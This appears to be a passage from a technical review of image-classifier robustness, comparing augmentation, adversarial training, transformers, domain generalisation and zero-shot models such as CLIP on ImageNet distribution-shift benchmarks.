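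## Do augmentation, adversarial training or new architectures close the gap?

Before web-trained models, most remedies kept ImageNet's photographs and labels and changed how a network learned from them. Developers altered the training images, trained the network on images designed to fool it, or redesigned the network itself. Many of these methods work well on the shift they were designed for, but that doesn't show whether they also help on new photographs. The testbed of Taori and colleagues allows a fairly direct check, because 86 of its models use such a remedy.

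### Stylised images against texture bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on texture than on shape to identify objects. To test this, they made images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, using a style-transfer algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 everyday categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time.

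A network may learn texture simply because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture carries no information about the class. They replaced the textures in each ImageNet image with the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The label stays the same, and the large contours mostly survive.

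To check that the shortcut was gone, they used BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can only use small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide reached 70 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but the same design reached only 10 percent when trained and tested on stylised images. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9 to 79 percent.

A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classified by shape in 81 percent of the conflict cases, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent after standard training. Training on both sets together raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, and further training on ImageNet alone raised it to 76.7 percent. That last step may undo the shift towards shape, however. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), a network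 trained on stylised images and then on ordinary ImageNet went back to classifying by texture in 79.7 percent of cases.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E(c, s) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

corruption error for c = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s),

and the mCE is the average over 15 corruptions, in percent. A value of 70 means 70 percent as many errors as AlexNet makes, not an error rate of 70 percent. Joint training on stylised and ordinary images lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although the training procedure never used any of them deliberately. In separate tests of the network trained only on stylised images, blur was the one distortion it handled worse than an ordinary network, possibly because paintings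 contain so many sharp edges.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Data augmentation means showing the network altered copies of its training images. Random cropping and mirroring are standard, but stronger alterations carry a risk: several in a row can ruin the picture. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *AugMix* to produce varied images that stay close to the original. For each training image, it works as follows:

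1. Draw three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, each at a random strength.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to one.
3. Blend this average with the original, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered image, and penalise the network if its predictions for the original and the two altered versions disagree.

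The training loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂),

where L is the ordinary classification loss, y is the correct label, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the network assigns to the classes for the three versions. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average. It is zero when they are identical. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

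Hendrycks and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A Wide ResNet had an error rate of 26.9 percent with standard training, 17.0 percent with a single random chain per image, and 14.7 percent with a single chain and the penalty. Mixing chains without the penalty gave 13.1 percent and the full method gave 11.2 percent, so the variety of the augmentations accounts for most of the gain.

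On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. Adding stylised images brought it to 64.9, but also raised the error on uncorrupted images from 22.4 to 25.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every operation that overlapped with an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes of contrast and brightness, so the test was not simply a repeat of the training. (That precaution only works for models trained on ImageNet. As Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, web collections already contain blurred and compressed images, and scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off.)

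DeepAugment alters training images in a less controlled way. It distorts the weights and internal signals of an image-to-image network, then passes the images through that network to produce odd but usually recognisable versions of them. Developers can combine it with AugMix.

Taori and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained with all these methods. The last column of the table approximates relative robustness. It is the change in effective robustness plus 1.11 times the change in ImageNet accuracy, where 1.11 is the slope that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2.

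| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) | Approximate relative robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 | – |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | 39.4 | +1.4 | −15.5 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 76.7 | 44.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
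| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gains nearly 17 points over ordinary training on corrupted images, but almost nothing on ImageNetV2. Among the networks that kept their ImageNet accuracy, DeepAugment has the highest effective robustness, at 0.7 points, which would close about 6 percent of the gap. This is barely outside the normal scatter, since three other ResNet-50s in the testbed, all trained without any remedy, range from −0.6 to +0.3. The network trained only on stylised images has the highest effective robustness in the table but by far the worst relative robustness, a combination that random guessing also produces.

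### From corruptions to photographs

The pattern holds well beyond these seven networks. Taori and colleagues measured the correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and effective robustness on natural shifts across the models with a robustness method or extra training data.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
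|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation may be low partly because most models lie within a point or so of the baseline trend, and a test set of 10,000 images is too small to measure such differences reliably. It therefore isn't proof that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Still, it is discouraging that even the models with the largest gains on corruptions have hardly moved off the trend line.

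An average over dozens of corruptions could also hide a few useful ones. Taori and colleagues looked at each separately and found correlations of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, for changes in brightness and colour saturation. But training on those corruptions doesn't produce the expected benefit. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes has an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, about the same as its baseline. A network trained on saturation changes lost only 1 point of accuracy on images with altered saturation, while an ordinary one lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

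In the same testbed, ResNet-50s trained on parts of ImageNet-C were mostly robust only to the corruptions they had seen. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues similarly concluded that augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble it. If so, removing overlapping operations by name, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, may not be enough to keep training augmentations distinct from test corruptions, because differently named operations can still change an image in similar ways.

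Augmentation does help on some natural shifts, possibly because they resemble the changes it makes to images. The clearest case is ImageNet-R, where a ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and a larger ResNeXt-101 with both has 11.2. Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-R rises to 0.76. Paintings and cartoons differ from photographs in texture and colour, which these augmentations disturb. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with ordinary textures, and ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background, so a network has much less to gain on either by ignoring texture.

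The single video frames in YTBB-Robust are a smaller exception. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images has an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, so it passes both tests. For training on Gaussian noise, the corresponding figures are 3.6 and 4.0 points. Video frames often have compression artefacts, which could explain the benefit of JPEG training, but Taori and colleagues do not determine the cause. They found no such gain across the other natural shifts.

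### Adversarial training

Augmentation draws its alterations at random. Adversarial training looks for the alteration that does the most damage to the current network, and then trains the network to resist it. Its objective has two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is a training image, y is its label, δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the training set. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation no larger than ε that gives the highest loss L, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The limit ε keeps the object recognisable. For pixel values from 0 to 255, a common limit is a change of 4 per value.

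Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a small random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss.
3. Change every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond ε back to the limit.
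5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the network's weights on the perturbed image.

In adversarial training, each round of the attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this makes training take about ten times as long, and they note that accuracy on normal images drops substantially.

Adversarial training works against the attacks it prepares for. Taori and colleagues attacked their models with four versions of PGD, each with 100 steps. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept an average accuracy of 21 percent, and one trained with the limit of 4 kept about 60. But the training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 62.4 percent. On ImageNetV2, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of 0.5 points and a relative robustness of roughly −14, by the same approximation as before. Adversarially trained networks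 also lose accuracy on some corruptions that change large areas of the image smoothly, such as reduced contrast.

Neighbouring video frames seem a better match for adversarial training, because they too are nearly identical images on which a network's answer should not change. In the version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust that requires a correct answer on every frame, ID accuracy is the network's accuracy on a single reference frame. Adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But for the ResNet-50s, which can be compared directly with the untreated network, the average relative robustness is −8.5 points.

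The two results are compatible, because relative robustness has two parts:

relative robustness = change in effective robustness + change in the OOD accuracy that the line predicts.

The 6.7 points are an average over all the adversarially trained models; for the ResNet-50s alone, effective robustness averages 4.3 points. If the ResNet-50 without adversarial training lies on the line, predicted accuracy must have fallen by 12.8 points to give a relative robustness of −8.5 (4.3 − 12.8). Adversarial training makes a network's predictions more consistent from frame to frame, but more of them are wrong even without the shift. On YTBB-Robust, the ResNet-50s have an average effective robustness of 3.9 points and a relative robustness of −0.7, so the two effects nearly cancel.

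Renditions are again the exception. One adversarially trained network in the testbed has an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, twice that of DeepAugment with AugMix, and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. It also contains denoising blocks, layers that smooth the network's internal signals, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. The three networks of this family reach only 62 to 68 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The trade is worthwhile for drawings and sculptures, but it lowers accuracy on photographs by ten points or more. A shift from texture to shape may partly explain the gain on renditions, since *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* found that an adversarially trained ResNet relies mostly on shape.

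AdvProp avoids most of the accuracy loss on normal images that adversarial training usually causes. It trains on normal and adversarial images together but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, so that the adversarial images do not distort how the network processes normal ones. An AdvProp version of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, reaches 57.8 percent on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model in the testbed trained without extra data. Its effective robustness there is 7.5 points, less than DeepAugment's, and much of its accuracy comes from a strong base network.

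An EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp reaches 85.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.3 percent for the same model trained with AutoAugment, a learned set of augmentations. Average accuracy on corrupted images is 68.9 percent with AdvProp and 62.8 percent with AutoAugment, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 0.7 and 0.3 points. AdvProp thus removes the main drawback of adversarial training, at least in large networks, but closes almost none of the gap on new photographs.

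### Convolutional networks and transformers

Taori and colleagues found that higher ImageNet accuracy explains nearly all the gains in out-of-distribution accuracy from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Anti-aliasing, a change designed for robustness, had little effect. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, so moving an object by one pixel can change the result. Anti-aliased networks blur the maps before shrinking them. Three anti-aliased ResNet-50s reach 42 to 44 percent accuracy on corrupted images, up from 41.6 percent without anti-aliasing, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stays slightly below zero.

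Vision transformers, which became popular after 2020, are a larger change. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image and builds up from neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses self-attention to let every patch draw on every other from the first layer. This immediate access to the overall layout could plausibly make the network less dependent on local texture.

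Early evidence that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks was weak because, as the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes, researchers often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In 2021, Yutong Bai and colleagues instead compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity under the same training recipe. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two were equally robust to adversarial attacks once the ResNet had the transformer's augmentation and optimiser. The transformer still did better on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and stylised images, and tests that removed individual components traced this advantage to self-attention.

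None of the three test sets shows whether these methods close the gap on new photographs. ImageNet-C and the stylised images are synthetic. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which biases any comparison with that network and also magnifies small differences between models. *In Transformer We Trust?* cites ImageNet-A accuracies of 28.1 percent for transformers and 6.5 percent for comparable BiT models, which are large ResNets. Taori and colleagues found that, above the accuracy of a ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet is associated with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, a difference of less than three points in ImageNet accuracy could account for the whole gap between the transformers and the BiT models.

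More recent studies don't settle the question either. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated images in which a shift such as snow or cartoon style gradually strengthens. Larger models lost less accuracy on average, though their higher ID accuracy may explain some of that. In a smaller test, with 100 classes and only the snow and cartoon shifts, a classifier built on a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) was less robust than an ordinary supervised classifier. Generated snow and cartoons are closer to ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R than to new photographs, so neither result is strong evidence about the gap on new photographs.

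*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) gradually changed how much the self-attention patterns of different patches repeat one another, using pairs of training runs with the same random seed, and compared effective robustness at matched accuracy. The attention patterns changed as intended, but effective robustness did not change with them. The intervention covered only about half the difference in structure between the training conditions under study, and it tested only one property of attention, so another property could still help.

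A third study, *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), shows why controlling for ID accuracy still matters. It compares a standard ConvNeXt with a version whose internal features rotate with the image when it is turned by 90 degrees. The modified network was more accurate by 15.3 points when the test moved from a collection of pet photographs to one of dogs, by 2.3 points on tumour images from new hospital slides, and by 1.5 points on scenes from a different collection. A built-in symmetry can also help a network learn more from a small training set, which would raise its ID accuracy too, so these raw differences under shift don't show whether the network is more robust or just learns better in general.

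These comparisons refine the 2020 finding more than they overturn it. Self-attention probably helps with some changes in style and image quality, but there is little evidence that it helps on new photographs when models have equal in-distribution accuracy.

### Training on several domains

The methods discussed so far train on ImageNet or altered versions of it. Domain generalisation trains a network on several kinds of image showing the same classes, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and tests it on a kind absent from training, such as sketches. Researchers hope that exposure to these differences will teach the network to ignore them.

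One approach, group distributionally robust optimisation, resembles adversarial training, but the maximum is over whole groups of images instead of pixel changes:

min over θ of max over groups g of E_g[ L(f_θ(x), y) ],

where E_g is the average over the images in group g. Training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Other methods add a penalty when the network's internal features differ between collections.

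In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared eight domain generalisation algorithms with standard training in a common testbed, DomainBed. Standard training, which pools all the training collections and minimises the average loss, performed as well as the specialised algorithms or better after careful tuning. Earlier claims of progress had often rested on comparisons with weakly tuned baselines. Choosing settings is unusually hard in this field because the test domain is supposed to be unknown, so tuning on it uses information that the method is meant to do without.

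Taori and colleagues saw a similarity between DomainBed's results and their own, although their testbed contained no domain-generalisation algorithms. DomainBed compares methods on the same held-out domains without fitting a baseline trend, so it measures something closer to relative than to effective robustness. Still, an algorithm that does not beat standard training on the new domain offers no useful gain there.

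*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives little reason to revise that judgement. It reports accuracy under shift for four ordinary architectures and the domain-generalisation algorithm CausIRL-M, each with and without pretraining on other data.

| Model | Controlled datasets, from scratch (%) | Controlled datasets, pretrained (%) | Real-world datasets, from scratch (%) | Real-world datasets, pretrained (%) |
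|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| Average of the four | 57.3 | 80.7 | 51.0 | 67.0 |
| CausIRL-M | 57.6 | 80.8 | 48.9 | 65.9 |

CausIRL-M stays within about two points of the average architecture in every column of the table. The order of the architectures depends on the pretraining. On the real-world datasets, the smallest ResNet is the best of the four when trained from scratch and the worst after pretraining, while the transformer moves from third to first. Pretraining adds an average of 23 points on the controlled datasets and 16 on the real-world ones. These are raw accuracies, so some of the increase will come from better recognition in general, but no change of architecture or algorithm in the table has an effect that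 large across all the datasets.

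## How much smaller is the gap for zero-shot models trained on web images?

The pretrained networks in that comparison still learned the task from labelled images. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a family of models trained on images and captions from the web. They can sort ImageNet's pictures into its 1,000 classes without training on its labelled images.

### How CLIP learns from captions

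A CLIP model has two parts. The image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training teaches the two encoders to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar ones for an image and someone else's. OpenAI used 400 million pairs and went through them 32 times, repeating these steps:

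1. Draw a batch of N image and caption pairs at random. For CLIP, N is 32,768.
2. Encode every image and every caption, and scale each vector to length 1. Call the results xᵢ for image i and yᵢ for its caption.
3. Multiply every image vector by every caption vector. This gives an N × N similarity matrix, whose entry xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. The true pairs are on the diagonal.
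4. Divide every entry by a small positive number τ, the temperature, and turn each row into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the entries and divides them by their sum. Row i now holds a probability for each caption, given image i. Do the same with the columns to get a probability for each image, given a caption.
5. Compute the loss, which is high when the true pairs have low probabilities, and adjust both encoders to reduce it.

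The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy, the average of one part for the rows and one for the columns:

L_rows = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

L_columns = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ]

L = (L_rows + L_columns) / 2

The row part of the loss is the same as an ordinary classifier's, except that the possible answers change with every batch. OpenAI's *CLIP*, which announced the models, describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to an image. A model that gave every snippet the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

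The temperature is necessary because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. With τ = 1, even a perfect match (similarity 1) against 32,767 perfect opposites (similarity −1) would get a probability of only 0.02 percent. A smaller τ magnifies the differences. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a similar model trained at Google that learned the temperature along with the encoders. In test runs, the temperature settled at about 1/64. At that value, a caption with a similarity 0.05 higher than another's is about 25 times as probable, compared with 5 percent more probable at τ = 1.

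### From class names to a classifier

After training, the text encoder can produce a classifier for any list of classes. A developer puts each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and encodes the prompts once. The image encoder then computes a vector for each picture, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt vector is most similar.

Take three classes and a photograph of a teapot, with invented similarities and a temperature of 1/64.

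| Prompt | Similarity to the image | Similarity / τ | Exponential, relative to the largest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a teapot" | 0.27 | 17.3 | 1.000 | 86% |
| "a photo of a goldfish" | 0.24 | 15.4 | 0.147 | 13% |
| "a photo of a banana" | 0.20 | 12.8 | 0.011 | 1% |

The model answers "teapot". Top-1 accuracy depends only on the order of the similarities. If the picture were a drawing, all three similarities might be lower, but the answer would still be right as long as the teapot prompt had the highest one.

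The prompt vectors do the same job as the weights in the last layer of an ordinary classifier, but they come from text instead of labelled pictures. OpenAI found that these classifiers can be sensitive to how the prompts are worded, and that finding good wording sometimes takes trial and error. A common remedy is to encode each class name in many templates and average the vectors. Jia and colleagues report that this averaging raised ALIGN's ImageNet accuracy by 2.9 points.

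In older research, "zero-shot" meant recognising classes for which the model had no training data. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* that web-trained models don't meet this definition. A picture of a golden retriever may come from a file named "my_golden_retriever.jpg", and a model that learns to connect the two has in effect seen a labelled example. They prefer the term "zero-shot transfer", which allows relevant examples during pretraining but none from the task itself.

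### The comparison with ImageNet models

OpenAI's researchers added their models to the testbed of Taori and colleagues and measured average accuracy on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the two sets of video frames. They compared accuracy on each set with ImageNet accuracy on the corresponding classes, then fitted one line for CLIP and another for standard ImageNet models, both on the logit scale. Taori and colleagues had also used seven natural conditions, but theirs did not include the sketches and renditions.

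Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the existing ImageNet models, including those with a robustness method. The gap shrank by up to 75 percent.

The researchers also compared their best model, ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide, with a ResNet-101. Both score 76.2 percent on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy can't explain any difference between them on a shifted set. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the researchers' figures, with the ResNet-101's gap as the baseline.

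| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) | Difference (points) | Share closed, if both score 76.2% on the ImageNet images of these classes | Share closed, if both score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 | 49% | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 | 69% | – |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 | 91% | 69% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 | 133% | 98% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 | 101% | 85% |

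ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, so 76.2 percent is the right reference for them. The other three sets cover only some of the classes, and ImageNet accuracy on those may be quite different. The 133 percent for ImageNet-R probably arises because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, not because CLIP recognises paintings and cartoons better than photographs of the same things. The last column therefore assumes that both models would score 90 percent on ImageNet images of the shared classes. The real scores may be different, and may also differ between the two models, so the exact percentages are more uncertain than the order of the sets. CLIP closes most of the gap on renditions and about half of it on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

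Independent scores in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) show that the comparison doesn't depend on an unusually weak ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 tested there is slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 77.2 percent, and scores 1 to 4 points higher on the five shifted sets. That difference is small compared with CLIP's lead on four of the sets, but it matters on ImageNetV2, where the lead is only 5.8 points.

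### Why 75 percent is a best case

The "up to 75 percent" figure is how much the best CLIP model reduced the average gap over seven test sets, so the reduction on any single set may differ. A developer whose new images resemble ImageNetV2 would see a smaller reduction, and one who needs to recognise cartoons would probably see a larger one.

ImageNet-A also inflates CLIP's average lead. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the closely related ResNet-101 scores near zero on it, while CLIP played no part in the selection. Leaving out ImageNet-A reduces CLIP's average lead over the ResNet-101 by about a fifth, from 41.2 points across the five sets in the table to 32.9, which is still large.

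The result depends just as much on which ImageNet accuracy is used as the reference. If 76.2 percent were used for all five sets, CLIP would seem to close 94 percent of the average gap. The published maximum is well below that, probably because the researchers matched the classes and included the video frames.

Smaller models gain less on some sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* includes a CLIP model with a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32, trained on the public LAION collection without the images most similar to the ImageNet validation set. It scores 62.1 percent on ImageNet, 21.5 on ImageNet-A and 42.8 on ObjectNet. It beats the study's ResNet-101 by 6 points on ObjectNet, while OpenAI's best model beats the ResNet-101 it was compared with by almost 40. The small model's lead is 32 points on ImageNet-R and 21 on ImageNet-Sketch,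 although it is 15 points less accurate than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares zero-shot and supervised models with the same type of image encoder, averaging accuracy over the same five shifts as the table above. A zero-shot ViT-B/16 trained on two billion LAION pairs reaches 70 percent on ImageNet and averages 60 percent on the shifted sets, while the supervised ViT-B/16 reaches 80 and 41 percent. The gap is therefore about 10 points for the zero-shot model and 39 for the supervised one.

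A small gap is less useful when accuracy is low on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. In the same study, a ResNet-101 trained on only 15 million image and caption pairs has a zero-shot accuracy of 34 percent on ImageNet and 21 percent on the shifted sets, a gap of 13 points. The supervised ResNet-101 has a gap of 40 points, but it is still more accurate on the shifted sets, at 31 percent.

### Can a model exploit patterns it never trained on?

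OpenAI conjectures that benchmark-trained models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. If most teapots in ImageNet stand on a table, a network trained there can use the table to recognize them, much as the classifier in Borji's example relies on sand and grass. A zero-shot model hasn't trained on ImageNet's particular mix of images, so it shouldn't be able to exploit patterns found only there. Those patterns don't raise its ImageNet score, and its accuracy should drop less on images that lack them.

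Consistent with this account, training a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but did not raise its average accuracy on the seven shifts.

This argument applies only to patterns peculiar to ImageNet. The researchers note that a zero-shot model can still rely on misleading patterns that its pretraining data share with the test data. If web images often show teapots on tables, CLIP can learn from the captions to treat a table as a clue, which will help on any test set where teapots also appear on tables. Low accuracy on teapots in odd places would show up only on a test set that breaks the pattern. ObjectNet was designed to break such patterns in backgrounds and viewpoints, so CLIP's 72.3 percent there is more informative than a similar score on ordinary photographs.

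CLIP's developers admit that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing the models, which a truly zero-shot setting would not allow. These checks could have favoured design choices that suit ImageNet. They are a much weaker influence than training on 1.28 million labelled images, and to the extent that they raised ImageNet accuracy alone, they would have made CLIP's gap look larger.

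A larger difficulty, which Salaudeen and colleagues raised, is that neither test set is clearly in-distribution for vision-language models. A small difference between CLIP's scores on ImageNet and on sketches could mean that it classifies images unlike its training data well, or that its training data covers sketches about as well as photographs.

The comparison also doesn't identify the cause of CLIP's smaller gap, because CLIP and the ResNet-101 differ in training data, form of supervision, architecture and size. The researchers warn that their results don't necessarily show that supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap, since CLIP's large and varied dataset or its use of language could also explain its robustness. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly treats its own table of CLIP and ResNet scores as a comparison of two whole systems,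 not as a controlled test of one component.

### Class names written for each test set

A zero-shot classifier has another advantage because its list of classes is only text. The two video sets use broader categories than ImageNet, so to test an ImageNet model on them, Taori and colleagues had to combine its predictions for all the ImageNet classes in each category. The "person" category in YTBB-Robust covers only the ImageNet classes baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, so an ImageNet model may have no suitable class for anyone else. With CLIP, a developer can write "person" as the class name.

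OpenAI's researchers found that building a separate classifier from each test set's class names raised average effective robustness by about 5 points, compared with using a single classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Test set | Change in accuracy from its own class names (points) |
|---|---|
| YTBB-Robust | +26.9 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +8.3 |
| ObjectNet | +2.3 |
| ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A | 0 |

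YTBB-Robust accounts for more than 70 percent of the total gain. The four sets that use ImageNet's classes gain nothing because their class names don't change. The small gain on ObjectNet is a little surprising, because its creators chose many of its classes to overlap with ImageNet's, but the names they gave these classes apparently describe the objects somewhat better.

This flexibility corrects a mismatch between two lists of labels, which is useful in practice but isn't robustness to a change in the images.

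### ALIGN, BASIC and LiT

Three other projects from 2021 obtained similar results. ALIGN is the closest to a replication of CLIP. Jia and colleagues trained an EfficientNet and a text encoder on 1.8 billion lightly filtered pairs of images and the short descriptions attached to them on web pages, and used CLIP's prompts. For BASIC, Pham and colleagues scaled the same method up to 6.6 billion pairs, 3 billion weights and batches of 65,536. The table gives their zero-shot accuracies.

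| Test set | CLIP (%) | ALIGN (%) | BASIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.4 | 85.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 92.2 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.7 | 75.0 | 84.1 |

The averages are calculated from the scores above them. Pham and colleagues give an average of 84.3 for BASIC, but that figure seems to include ImageNet itself. ALIGN's scores are very close to CLIP's, even though another company collected its data by a different method and used a convolutional image encoder. The result therefore doesn't depend on one dataset or on vision transformers.

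In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) froze the weights of a pretrained image encoder and trained only the text encoder to match it. Their best model reached 85.2 percent on ImageNet and 82.5 percent on ObjectNet, a difference of 2.7 points. The difference is 3.9 points for CLIP, 4.2 for ALIGN and 3.4 for BASIC, although none of these figures adjusts for ObjectNet's smaller set of classes.

ImageNetV2 allows a stricter check because it has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, and the line fitted by Recht and colleagues gives the accuracy to expect on it from an ordinary model. The next table applies that line to the three models and to the smaller LAION-trained one.

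| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy on the line (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 62.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 | +6.0 | 45% |
| Best OpenAI CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.4 | +5.7 | 48% |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 70.1 | 64.6 | +5.5 | 47% |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 80.6 | 74.9 | +5.7 | 53% |

BASIC is slightly more accurate than any model used to fit the line. A line fitted on the logit scale would predict roughly one point more for it, so its advantage may be nearer 5 points. The four models' ImageNet accuracies span more than 20 points, but each closes about half of the gap on ImageNetV2. By contrast, models trained on ImageNet with different architectures or robustness methods had mostly stayed within a point of the line. The four models still lose about 5 to 7 points, while the five trained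 people in the study by Shankar and colleagues lost less than one point.

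## Does the gain survive when the model is fine-tuned?

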